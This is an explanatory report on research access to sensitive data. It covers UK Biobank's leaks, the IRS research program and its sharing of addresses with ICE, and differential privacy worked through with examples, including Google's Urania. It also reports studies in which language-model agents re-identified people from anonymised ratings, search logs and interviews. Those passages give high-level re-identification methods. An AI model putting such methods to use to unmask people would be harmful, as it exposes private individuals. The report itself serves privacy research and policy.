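Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers using UK Biobank data accidentally published participants' data along with it. From July to December 2025, UK Biobank sent 80 legal notices to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, according to The Next Web. In March 2026 the Guardian found that such data had appeared online dozens of times. One file listed hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. With a volunteer's help, a reporter used the volunteer's month and year of birth and details of a major operation to find their hospital record.

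Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants that there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". This is weak reassurance, because someone who recognised a neighbour in a downloaded file would have no reason to report it to UK Biobank. The charity's later figure of fewer than one person in 500,000 over 14 years has the same weakness, since it includes only the cases the charity learned of.

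UK Biobank learned of a more serious leak in April 2026, when an anonymous researcher reported that someone was selling participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three seemed to offer data on individual participants, and one of those was advertised as covering all 500,000. Alibaba removed them, and the charity believes nobody bought the data.

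A minister told the House of Commons that this was "a legitimate download" by an accredited organisation rather than a cyber-attack. Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026) records a Liberal Democrat in the House of Lords replying that this was the problem. UK Biobank's own investigation casts doubt on the description "legitimate". According to the hospitals involved, two of the three leaks came from people who weren't registered on the projects and had used colleagues' accounts. UK Biobank has not fully explained the third, and says it had little opportunity to verify what the hospitals told it.

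UK Biobank shut the platform to everyone on 23 April, banned the institutions involved and apologised to its participants. Its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* now requires researchers to use a checking tool before they post code on GitHub, and the possible penalties include permanent bans. In a separate case, the charity suspended a major American university because a researcher there had been careless with data.

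These steps can't bring back copies that researchers have already downloaded. About 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting their copies, though their contracts had ended. About 1,200 projects still held copies legitimately in April 2026, and the last should end by April 2027. A volunteer who withdraws now can't be sure that every copy of her record will be deleted.

Output checking is also a much bigger job at this scale. When UK Biobank closed the platform, it emailed 28,582 researchers. It estimates that checking all their results by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system that uses AI. Its estimates of when the system will be ready range from the end of 2026 to the middle of 2027. OpenSAFELY can have two people examine every file partly because it has far fewer users.

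In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) planned to reopen the platform in stages from September, with no downloads at first, then a limited number after manual checks. According to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, the platform was still closed on 22 October, when Collins said an outside security firm had approved it and the charity was waiting for government permission. A University of Manchester notice, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), invites researchers to discuss the "staged reopening" on 16 December.

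### What care.data lacked

In 2013 NHS England began planning care.data, a programme to copy coded information from GP records across England into a central database, link it to hospital records and share it with researchers and companies. Unlike UK Biobank, whose participants had signed a consent form, care.data would include patients unless they opted out, and many patients didn't know about the plan. In January 2014 the NHS sent households a leaflet, but it contained no opt-out form and many people did not remember receiving it. After protests from doctors and privacy campaigners, NHS England paused the programme that February, and the government closed it in 2016.

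People objected to who might use their care.data records and to how little say they had. Nobody had hacked the database, and better encryption would not have saved the program, because a patient can believe a computer is perfectly secure and still not want an insurance company to use it.

UK Biobank's withdrawal figures suggest the same thing. By 22 May 2026, 158 people had withdrawn after the attempted sale. Earlier news reports about researchers in China using the data had led to 166 withdrawals, and reports about insurance companies had led to 31. These numbers are small compared with the 425,000 participants the charity can still contact, but news about who was using the data led about as many people to withdraw as the attempted sale did.

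The charity also found that people were angriest about how late it told them. Many learned of the sale from the news because the charity didn't send its last letters until 7 May, two weeks after the minister's statement.

OpenSAFELY doesn't ask each patient for consent either. It won support from the British Medical Association, the Royal College of GPs and medConfidential, all of which had opposed earlier plans for national GP data. Patients can opt out through their GP. Londonwide LMCs, which represents GPs in London, says practices must let approved researchers run queries. They also have to activate the wider service, and more than 80 per cent had agreed to by January 2026, according to minutes from OpenSAFELY (2026).

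This is weaker than asking everyone, but it at least lets patients and their doctors see what researchers do with the records. It doesn't settle every argument about consent. The group medConfidential complains in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that some AI projects work around patients' choices.

An AI company should expect similar reactions if it lets outsiders study its users' conversations. Strict technical limits would not satisfy a user who objects to the study itself. Before the study starts, the company should therefore tell users which outsiders will study their chats and why, and give them an easy way to refuse.

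### Permits under the European Health Data Space

The EU's European Health Data Space regulation, which came into force in March 2025, will give researchers a common way to apply for health records. Each country must set up a health data access body. Researchers apply to it for a permit, explaining what data they need and how they will use it. The body has three months to decide, which it can extend to six. If it grants the permit, hospitals and other data holders must provide the data.

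The researcher works in a secure processing environment and can download only results that contain no personal data. If she needs only statistics, she can ask the body to calculate them. Permitted purposes include medical research and training AI for health care. The regulation forbids using the data to advertise or to set insurance premiums. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, although countries may make exceptions for some important public purposes.

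If anonymous data would not answer the researcher's question, she can work with individual records with the names removed. This arrangement is closer to UK Biobank's platform with proper output checks than to OpenSAFELY, where researchers never see a patient's record.

Most of these rules apply from 26 March 2029, and those for genetic data and several other categories from March 2031. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the UK Biobank sale to argue that oversight must continue after a researcher gets access, and that the new European system will need someone accountable for what later happens to the data. That seems right, since the Chinese hospitals' projects had all passed UK Biobank's initial checks.

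The regulation probably won't help people who want to study ordinary chatbot logs, because it covers health care providers and companies that make health products or wellness apps. It might cover a chatbot designed for health advice.

### Lithium in a table and in a chat

OpenSAFELY tells new users that its GP data consists of structured fields and codes. UK Biobank does not release unedited free text from health records. Both have therefore avoided the main difficulty with usage logs, which is unedited free text, so we can only infer how well their methods would work on chats.

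In a GP's records, every lithium prescription has one of a limited number of codes. A reviewer who searched chats for "lithium" would get much less reliable results:

| Invented message | Does the search find it? | Is it about the medicine? |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I drink wine while I'm on lithium?" | Yes | Yes |
| "Is ibuprofen safe with Priadel?" (a brand of lithium) | No | Yes |
| "I forgot my mood tablets again" | No | Possibly |
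| "Can I post a lithium battery to an island?" | Yes | No |

The reviewer could add Priadel to the search, but no list would cover every misspelling and nickname. Dummy data would not help much. A program can produce a plausible patient record by picking an age, a code and a date, but a plausible chat needs the odd wording that makes real chats hard to search. If a language model wrote the dummy chats, they would mostly contain predictable phrases. Public collections such as WildChat are better for practice, though Anthropic's pilot showed their limits.

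A language model could search the chats instead of a word list, but, as with Claude's labels, someone would have to check several hundred of its answers against real chats. A few vetted people could do that in a secure environment while everyone else worked with dummy data. This would expose several hundred users' chats to those few people, which seems justified by the need to know whether a study of millions is right.

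Output checking would work as usual for counts. But for a result such as "a user wanted help applying to run an island's only secondary school", the checker would have to guess how many people it could describe. Software can't yet be trusted to do this alone. In the *CLIOPATRA* tests, the automatic checker let through descriptions that revealed people's illnesses.

AI models are even harder to check. UK Biobank warns that if a researcher trains a model on the records and takes it away, people could prompt it to reproduce participants' data. A person can't detect this by looking at the model's billions of numbers. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that models trained on the most dangerous biological data should stay in the secure environment. They count OpenSAFELY among the examples of researchers bringing code to data on a large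 scale, but note that this experience does not include large AI training runs.

### Who would run the code?

SafeInsights, an American project for education research, is trying a similar approach with logs from online learning platforms. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*. Researchers will write code using synthetic examples and submit it to the platform that holds the students' data, which will review the code, run it and check the results before returning them. Because the system is still under development, the team tested its analysis on a public data set of maths exercises. Those records are simpler than chats, since they are mostly fields such as the problem, the skill and whether the answer was correct.

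Letting the platform approve both the code and the results is reasonable when a researcher is studying how children learn fractions. In an audit of an AI company, the same arrangement would let the company block awkward questions or delay embarrassing results. OpenSAFELY divides these jobs. NHS England approves the projects, two software companies store the records, and the output checkers have come from Oxford and two other universities. An AI audit would need a similar division, with independent people checking the results and deciding disputes.

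The method should suit searches of training data better than studies of chats. A publisher already has the articles it is looking for, so it could test its search program on any public collection of web pages and then send the program to the company. The program could return the number of matching passages and their locations with little risk to anyone's privacy. Lawyers would still have to inspect some matches, but they could make far fewer trips to a locked room.

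In a lawsuit, a public log of the lawyers' searches could reveal their strategy to the other side. The court could seal the log until the case ended, much as OpenSAFELY lets researchers keep some code private while they work. In November 2024, the publishers suing OpenAI could have used such a log to work out exactly which searches they had lost.

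## Tax records: sworn researchers, synthetic files and added noise

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, lets a few outside economists see individual tax records, but only after taking them on as unpaid staff, whereas OpenSAFELY never shows researchers a patient's record. The IRS has also worked with the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, on a system that would give many more people answers from the same tax records, with random noise added to the answers to protect taxpayers.

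### Becoming an unpaid employee

Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, makes tax returns confidential unless the tax code authorises their disclosure. Under section 7213, *Unauthorized disclosure of information*, a current or former federal employee or contractor who breaks this rule commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

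Outside researchers can apply to the Joint Statistical Research Program. Suppose an economist wants to know whether a change in a tax credit led more mothers of twins to go back to work. Under the IRS's *2026 Joint Statistical Research Program Call for Proposals*, her project would go roughly like this:

1. She applies in September 2026, listing the data she needs and the tables and charts she plans to produce. She has to be a US citizen to lead the project, and must show that it would help tax administration and that public data would not be enough.
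2. The IRS announces its choices on 4 January 2027. If it picks her, she passes a background check, and her university signs a contract that lets her act as an unpaid IRS employee for up to two years at a time.
3. She and an IRS contact write a charter that fixes the question, the data, the team and the timetable.
4. An IRS employee builds an extract of the records for her project, and she analyses it on IRS equipment.
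5. Before she publishes or presents anything, IRS staff check that it does not identify a taxpayer, reveal confidential IRS processes or go beyond her proposal.

A sworn researcher's status as an employee makes her access to tax records lawful and also exposes her to criminal penalties. A researcher who breaks a non-disclosure agreement with an AI company would usually risk only a lawsuit.

The IRS promises not to censor or veto any findings, which is more than OpenAI promised METR. But the programme suits economists better than investigators, because the IRS chooses the projects and the rule about confidential processes could hinder a study of the IRS itself, for instance of how it picks people to audit.

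The Joint Statistical Research Program is also small. The IRS page *2026 Joint Statistical Research Program application window opening soon* lists only five earlier calls for proposals, from 2012 to 2023. The IRS postponed the 2025 call until it had enough staff, according to *2025 Joint Statistical Research Program application window postponed*.

*A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (Barrientos, Williams and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2014 study by Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff as an example of what economists have done with tax data. The three economists studied whether teachers affect their pupils' adult lives by matching the school records of more than a million children to later tax records. They estimated that replacing one of the worst 5 per cent of teachers with an average one would raise the lifetime income of a single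 class by about $250,000 in present value. They could not have done this with published tables, because they had to follow each child into adulthood.

### A contractor who took the job to steal

The threat of prison did not stop Charles Littlejohn. Stoll (2026), in *Appeals Court Affirms 5-Year Prison Term for Source who Leaked Tax Info*, quotes a court opinion that tells the story. Littlejohn became an IRS consultant in 2017 so that he could steal Donald Trump's tax returns. In 2019 he gave them to a reporter at the New York Times, which began publishing articles about them weeks before the 2020 election. He also stole information about some 7,600 of the wealthiest Americans and 600 organisations and leaked it to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. ProPublica used data about at least 152 of these victims in about 50 articles. (Stoll says a company he owned was among those affected.)

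Littlejohn pleaded guilty in 2023 and received the maximum sentence of five years. He lost his appeal in July 2026, as Tillman (2026) reported in *Trump tax leaker Littlejohn loses appeal of prison sentence*.

Some employees break the rules out of curiosity. Political Wire's *IRS Employees Looked at Celebrities’ Tax Records* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal story about an inspector general's report, which found that dozens of IRS employees had improperly viewed the records of celebrities, officials and business leaders between 2022 and 2025. Such viewing is illegal even if the employee tells nobody outside the government. Speck's *Three Intersections of Taxpayer Privacy and the IRS* (2026) mentions another allegation from the same few weeks, that IRS officials had leaked an employee's tax information to the Justice Department to punish whistleblowing.

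Separate extracts are a good defence against leaks like Littlejohn's, because a researcher with a file on mothers of twins could leak that file but could not look up a president's tax records. But Littlejohn wasn't a visiting researcher, and rules for visitors don't restrict staff and contractors who already have wider access. The privacy of an AI company's users also depends on how many of its own staff and contractors can open their chats.

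### Addresses for immigration officers

In 2025 the IRS decided to share taxpayers' records for a purpose unrelated to tax. Congress had restricted such sharing after Watergate, but section 6103 has an exception for criminal investigations. Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people it suspected of living in the country unlawfully.

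The law requires an agency making such a request to supply the taxpayer's address, which helps show that it has a particular person in mind. The IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code. It shared 47,289 records with ICE before a judge blocked the policy.

Two lawsuits over the sharing had different results. In February 2026, a federal appeals court denied immigrant groups' request to halt the agencies' agreement (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The trial judge had found that the law allows the IRS to disclose addresses if it meets the conditions (Parker Tax Pro Library).

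The other lawsuit was about whether the IRS had met them. In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), a federal district court held that the disclosure was unlawful. The IRS then admitted a mistake involving fewer than 5 per cent of the people it matched, which was to give ICE more address information when ICE had only incomplete addresses for them, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*. The judge said the admission showed that the IRS had broken the law about 42,000 times (Farrell, 2026, *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says*). That is far more than 5 per cent of the matches, presumably because she also counted requests without a proper address.

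The D.C. Circuit upheld the block in September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". In October, First Circuit judges suggested that the government's reading of the exception could let it obtain nearly anyone's tax return, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

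The limits on why tax records can be shared held up in court, but only after ICE had already received some people's records. Chat logs usually have weaker protection, because an AI company that promises to share them only for research can often change its own policy, whereas only Congress can change section 6103.

### Invented taxpayers and a server with the real ones

Direct access will probably never suit more than a small number of economists. Barrientos and colleagues note that clearance can take several months and that secure research centres can be hundreds of miles away; one member of the team was 417 miles from the nearest centre. The IRS also produces a file of sampled tax returns for wider use, but over the years it has removed and distorted more and more of the information to protect privacy.

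The Urban Institute and the IRS have planned an alternative with two parts. One is a synthetic file, which contains only invented taxpayers. A program learns the patterns in real returns, such as how income varies with age, and generates artificial returns with similar patterns. Researchers can use the file to explore ideas and test their code.

A good synthetic file lets people test programs, as OpenSAFELY's dummy data does, and also gives them a rough idea of the answer. But the file can be badly wrong about any pattern its makers left out. If they did not model how having twins affects mothers' work, the economist might find no effect in the file even if the real tax returns show a large one.

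The other part, a validation server, is meant to solve this problem. The economist submits her finished program, the server runs it on the real returns, and she gets the results. The US Census Bureau offered a similar service for two synthetic data sets until September 2022. Staff normally have to check such results before release, which is slow and depends on their judgement. The Urban Institute's team wanted to know whether differential privacy could replace that review.

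### What ε means

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what comes out. Imagine two data sets, D and D′, which are identical except that one of them has an extra record. M is a program that answers a question about the data and adds random noise. It satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers:

> Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

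Here Pr means probability and e is about 2.718. No answer can be more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it, or the other way round. The data holder chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε gives more privacy.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular woman's record is in the data. The table shows how sure the answer could make him.

| ε | Largest ratio (e^ε) | Most he could believe after seeing the answer |
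|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and he would learn much less from most answers. They hold even if he knows every other record in the data, so they also apply to the kind of subtraction that exposed the island teacher in the clean room.

### Noise on 50,000 and on 20

The server can draw the noise for a count from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The curve's width, called its scale, is the most that one record can change the answer, divided by ε. If each person has one record, adding or removing a person changes a count by at most 1, so with ε = 0.1 the scale is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. The average size of the noise, ignoring its sign, is then 10, and the noise falls between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time.

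| True count | Usual range of answers | Error at the edge of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49,970 to 50,030 | 0.06% |
| 20 | −10 to 50 | 150% |

An error of 30 wouldn't matter to anyone studying 50,000 taxpayers, but the answer for the group of 20 is nearly useless, and about one time in 15 it would be negative.

A scale of 10 is exactly enough to satisfy the formula. Suppose the true count is 20 with one woman's record and 19 without it, and the server returns 25. The noise is 5 in the first case and 6 in the second. With this curve, the probability of noise of size x is proportional to e^(−x/10), so the ratio between the two cases is e^(−0.5) ÷ e^(−0.6), or e^0.1. No other result gives a higher ratio, because the two true counts are only one apart.

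### People with many records, and people with many questions

The calculation changes if one person can have many records, as in a usage log. Suppose a researcher counts conversations about medicines, and removing one user could lower the count by 200. With noise of scale 10, each conversation still has an ε of 0.1, but the user has an ε of 200 × 0.1 = 20. That allows a result to be up to e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely with the user's data as without it, which is no real protection. To give the user an ε of 0.1, the noise would need a scale of 2,000.

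The researcher could count users instead of conversations, which would bring the noise scale back to 10. She could also keep at most five conversations from each user, for a scale of 50. Both methods hide heavy use, so an auditor looking for someone who had split a harmful request across ten sessions would see only one user with the first method and at most five conversations with the second.

Repeated questions also weaken privacy. If a researcher asks 100 questions with ε = 0.1 each, the total is ε = 10. If all 100 questions are the same, averaging the answers reduces the typical error from about 10 to about 1. To keep the total ε at 0.1, the server would have to add noise of scale 1,000 to every answer.

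The ε values are not added together if the questions concern separate groups. If each taxpayer belongs to only one state, a table of counts for all 50 states, each with an ε of 0.1, has a total ε of 0.1, not 5. Data holders can also use a looser version of the definition, which allows a tiny probability, δ (delta), that the limit fails. This often lets them answer more questions with the same amount of noise.

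The server still needs a total limit, known as a privacy budget, and must stop answering once researchers reach it, so somebody has to decide who gets to ask. If an AI company ran such a server for its usage logs, it could use up the budget on questions with flattering answers before critics could ask theirs. It would be better for an independent body to divide the budget.

Barrientos and colleagues say there is no consensus on how large the budget should be. Early researchers suggested that an ε of 2 or 3 would release too much, but organisations have since used much higher values. Google's reports on people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic used 2.64 a day, or about 79 a month. The Census Bureau used the equivalent of 17.41, with a tiny δ, for the population figures that states use to redraw voting districts. At such levels the formula alone guarantees very little privacy, although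 the real risk may be far below the limit it sets.

### How well it works for tax research

Barrientos and colleagues tested the available methods on 172,415 records from the IRS's 2012 file of sampled returns and on a Census Bureau survey of 157,959 people. They ran each method 100 times at each of several values of ε.

Tables of counts worked well. The team counted the people in each income band and then computed running totals across the bands, as a researcher would to find how many people earn less than a given amount. The next table shows the largest error in any of these totals, as a share of everyone counted, in a typical run with Laplace noise.

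| ε | Survey | Tax file |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.19% | 12.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.54% | 3.15% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.36% |

Estimates of averages were also accurate, but for some statistics accuracy depended heavily on the method. The team estimated the incomes that divide taxpayers into ten equal groups. With ε = 1, the best method was typically wrong by $34 on the tax file and the worst by $6,525.

Economists often need regression, which estimates how one thing varies with another when other factors stay the same. Barrientos and colleagues repeated a published analysis of education and earnings using the survey. In the results without noise, women's earnings were 17.5 per cent higher for each extra year of education. With the more accurate of the two best methods and ε = 1, nine in ten noisy estimates fell between 12.0 and 23.5 per cent. With ε = 5, nine in ten fell between 16.1 and 19.0 per cent.

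A researcher also needs a confidence interval, the range within which the true figure probably lies. The team calculated intervals in two ways. The first method ignored the added noise, so its intervals were about as wide as those in the original analysis but often in the wrong place. With ε = 1, only 24 per cent of its results for education agreed with the original, meaning that the effect had the same direction and statistical significance and the two intervals overlapped. The second method allowed for the noise and agreed 86 per cent of the time, but its typical interval was about 15 times as wide as the original. With ε = 5, agreement rose to 62 per cent for the first method and 93 per cent for the second, but the second method's intervals were still more than four times as wide as the original ones.

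Education was one of the easier cases. In a regression on the tax file, the correct value of one figure was −28.4. Even with ε = 5, 90% of the answers fell anywhere between about −346 and 343, so a researcher who received one of them could not tell whether the true effect was positive or negative.

Regression does badly partly because it needs many totals, which must all share the same budget. A model with six estimates, like the one for education, needs 28 totals. Very high incomes are another problem, because the noise must be large enough to hide the richest person who could be in the data. Suppose a server calculates the average income of 50,000 people with ε = 0.1. If nobody can earn more than $1 million, the noise in the total has a scale of $10 million, or $200 a person. If the limit is $1 billion, the noise is $200,000 a person, which makes the average worthless.

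Barrientos and colleagues conclude that the methods are practical for simple statistics but that regression needs an ε of at least 5. Their tests slightly favored the methods because they took the highest and lowest values from the data itself, while a user of a real server would have to guess them. They also found that if a program queries a group with nobody in it, the error message reveals for certain that the group is empty, a leak that is easy to overlook.

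People who will never work at the IRS could therefore use a validation server to answer many simple questions, but the economist studying mothers of twins would probably still have to become an unpaid IRS employee.

### Urania: the same mathematics for chats

Researchers at Google have applied differential privacy to chatbot conversations. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system that, like Anthropic's Clio, sorts conversations into groups and describes each group. Clio depends on Claude to follow instructions about leaving out private details. Urania adds noise at several points instead, so its guarantee holds even if the language model ignores its instructions. It works in five steps:

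1. As in Clio, a language model summarises each conversation and software turns the summaries into numbers.
2. Software sorts the conversations into groups with a noisy version of k-means, the method that Clio uses.
3. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops any group that then seems too small.
4. The model reads summaries of some conversations from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
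5. The model writes a name and description for the group from those keywords alone.

In the last step, the model writes the description from the noisy results alone, so it can't reveal more about a conversation than they do. If the data included the island teacher's question about lithium, the model would not receive the question. It might receive the keywords "medication" and "employment", but only if they were common in the group.

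Clio's code was not public, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified copy and compared Urania with it. They ran both on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. Each ε in the table is the sum across all noisy steps, including the one that builds the keyword list.

| Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|
| No limit (no noise) | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
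| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the second setting to about 300 at the last. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared. Uncommon topics seem the most likely to have disappeared, and they may be what an auditor most wants to find. Liu and colleagues call the last setting "high privacy", although an ε of 5 still allows a ratio of 148.

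Many descriptions also became vague. In one conversation, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The copy of Clio grouped the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list. A general list of 200 words would probably not include "lithium" either, so a researcher studying the drug would have to add it in advance.

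A language model compared the two systems' descriptions and chose Urania's 62 to 70 per cent of the time. But when the model scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, and Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the missing detail more.

The team also tested whether an attacker could tell from the descriptions that a sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.58 against the copy of Clio and 0.53 against Urania. The gap is small, the attack was simple, and the test used only about 100 invented conversations. The much stronger attack in *CLIOPATRA* is better evidence that systems like Clio can leak. Peter Kairouz of Google worked on both that paper and *Urania*, so he has an interest in the comparison.

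Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, not everything a person has written. The people who donated their ChatGPT histories had about 162 conversations each. For someone with that many in the data, a total ε of 5 could rise to 810, which guarantees nothing. Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together to future work. Urania also doesn't protect the original log, which the company still holds.

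Google has since used the system on real users' conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) covers requests to Nano Banana, Google's tool for making and editing images. People often upload pictures of themselves and their families, which is a good reason not to let researchers browse the requests. Others are trying to improve on Urania, and *SHIP* (2026) compares a newer method with Urania and other systems that offer strict differential privacy.

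### When someone has to read the conversation

Adding noise suits counts because a slightly wrong count is still useful, but the method doesn't work for conversations. Software could change a few random words in the teacher's question about lithium, but her neighbours might still recognise her. If it changed enough words to prevent that, nobody could judge whether the chatbot had given her good advice.

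Under differential privacy with a small ε, the output must be almost equally likely whether or not a particular user's conversation is in the data. A reviewer therefore can't learn from it what the user asked or what the chatbot answered, and more careful editing wouldn't change that.

The New York Times case needed both a count and the chats themselves. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' articles in 20 million chats. If a server had given the publishers only a noisy count of the copies, with ε = 0.1, it could easily have been anywhere from −6 to 54, and they could not have told whether there were any copies. With ε = 1, the count would usually have been between 21 and 27, which is accurate enough to show that copying was rare. But the publishers would still have had to read the 24 chats to find out whether ChatGPT had produced the passages itself or repeated text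 that a user had pasted in.

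## How easily people can be re-identified

Adding noise can't protect a conversation that someone has to read, so data holders usually remove names and other identifying details instead. Researchers have spent about 20 years testing how well that works, mostly on data that companies had released publicly.

### AOL's searches and Netflix's ratings

On 4 August 2006 the internet company AOL put about 20 million web searches online for researchers, made by more than 650,000 people over three months. AOL had replaced each account name with a number, so each person's searches were still grouped together. It removed the file within days, but people had already copied it, and copies are still online.

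User 4417749 in AOL's released search data had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in one housing development. *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a New York Times story explaining how these searches led to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. She often researched her friends' illnesses, so anyone who connected the searches with her name might have assumed she was ill herself.

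Two months later Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers. It offered $1 million to whoever could best improve its recommendations. The file contained only films, ratings, dates and a code for each subscriber. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves in it.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that this was wrong. Their program started with a few facts about what someone had watched and scored every record by how well it matched. Rarely rated films counted for more, because thousands of people have rated any blockbuster. The program accepted the best match only if it scored well ahead of the runner-up, and otherwise reported that the person was not in the file.

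| What the attacker knows about a subscriber | Records the program could single out |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two possibly wrong, with dates up to 14 days out | 99% |
| Two ratings, with dates up to 3 days out | 68% |
| Eight less popular films, two possibly wrong, with no dates | 84% |

To check for false matches, they deleted the target's record and ran the program again. It usually reported correctly that there was no match.

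These figures show how distinctive the records were, but an attacker still needed to know something about the subscriber. A colleague who chats with the subscriber about films might know enough. A stranger could look at public reviews, and Narayanan and Shmatikov found some people's Netflix records from their ratings on the film website IMDb. They tried only a few dozen IMDb users, so this doesn't show how many subscribers a stranger could have found.

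AI agents can now re-identify people without a specially written program. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents plain instructions and two slightly inaccurate ratings by one of 1,000 Netflix subscribers. GPT-5 picked the right person 79 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for the 2008 method and 53 per cent for Claude 4.5.

The team also gave 40 of the AOL search histories to an agent with web access, and it named ten people whose identities the team could confirm from public evidence. The team had chosen histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so the share identified would be lower than a quarter across all AOL users.

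### Language models as detectives

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, by searching the web. The users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, but the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. The model named 226 people correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and usually gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

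People who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates may be too high for people who want to stay anonymous.

In a larger test, researchers tried to match LinkedIn profiles to the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the system so that 99 per cent of its answers were correct, it found 45 per cent of the people. A version of the Netflix method found 0.1 per cent.

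People who write more are easier to re-identify. The team also split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them. When one match in ten was allowed to be wrong, they matched 3 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. This suggests that keeping all of a person's chats together in usage logs makes that person easier to re-identify.

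In most of these tests, everyone had a match to find. A real attacker would not know who had a match, and false matches become a bigger problem when few people do. For example, only 100 of 10,000 chat users might have left enough traces online to be identifiable. A program that correctly named 45 of those 100 but also named 1 per cent of the other 9,900 would produce 45 correct matches and 99 false ones.

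More cautious settings reduce this problem. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method could find about 9 per cent of those people, with nine in ten of its matches correct. The false matches could still do harm, for example by linking someone to a stranger's medical questions.

### The published Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI had conducted with professionals about how they use AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. A model with web search looked for the publications. It returned matches with very high confidence for seven interviews, and Li accepted six of them after checking by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost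 less than 50 cents.

Finding a paper does not always identify the interviewee, because a paper may have many authors. But some of the matches were theses, which have only one author.

Lermen and colleagues tested their system on 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that it had named nine people correctly and two wrongly. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) later covered the whole collection.

| Study | Interviews tried | Matches the researchers accepted |
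|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 | 43 (3.4%) |

The lowest rate is the best estimate for the whole collection, because the other two studies focused on scientists who had described their research. None of the matches in the three studies could be checked against a list of the real names.

When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, so they could reasonably have expected to stay anonymous.

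### Why text is harder to clean than a table

In a table, the data holder knows which column contains dates of birth and can delete it or keep only the year. In a conversation, identifying details can appear anywhere and take any form. If a teacher mentioned working at "the only secondary school on an island", software that looks for names and numbers would find nothing to mask in that phrase.

Chatbots also encourage people to add details. In an example from Ko and colleagues, a search for "knee pain" reveals very little, but a chatbot may ask how the injury happened, and the user may explain when, where and during which sport.

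Researchers tested re-identification on ChatGPT conversations from their own group of at most 12 people. After masking names, email addresses and file paths, they gave an AI agent 30 conversations that seemed relevant to privacy. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining clues from several conversations with public information. One success doesn't show how often this would work, but it does show that people can be re-identified from ordinary chats.

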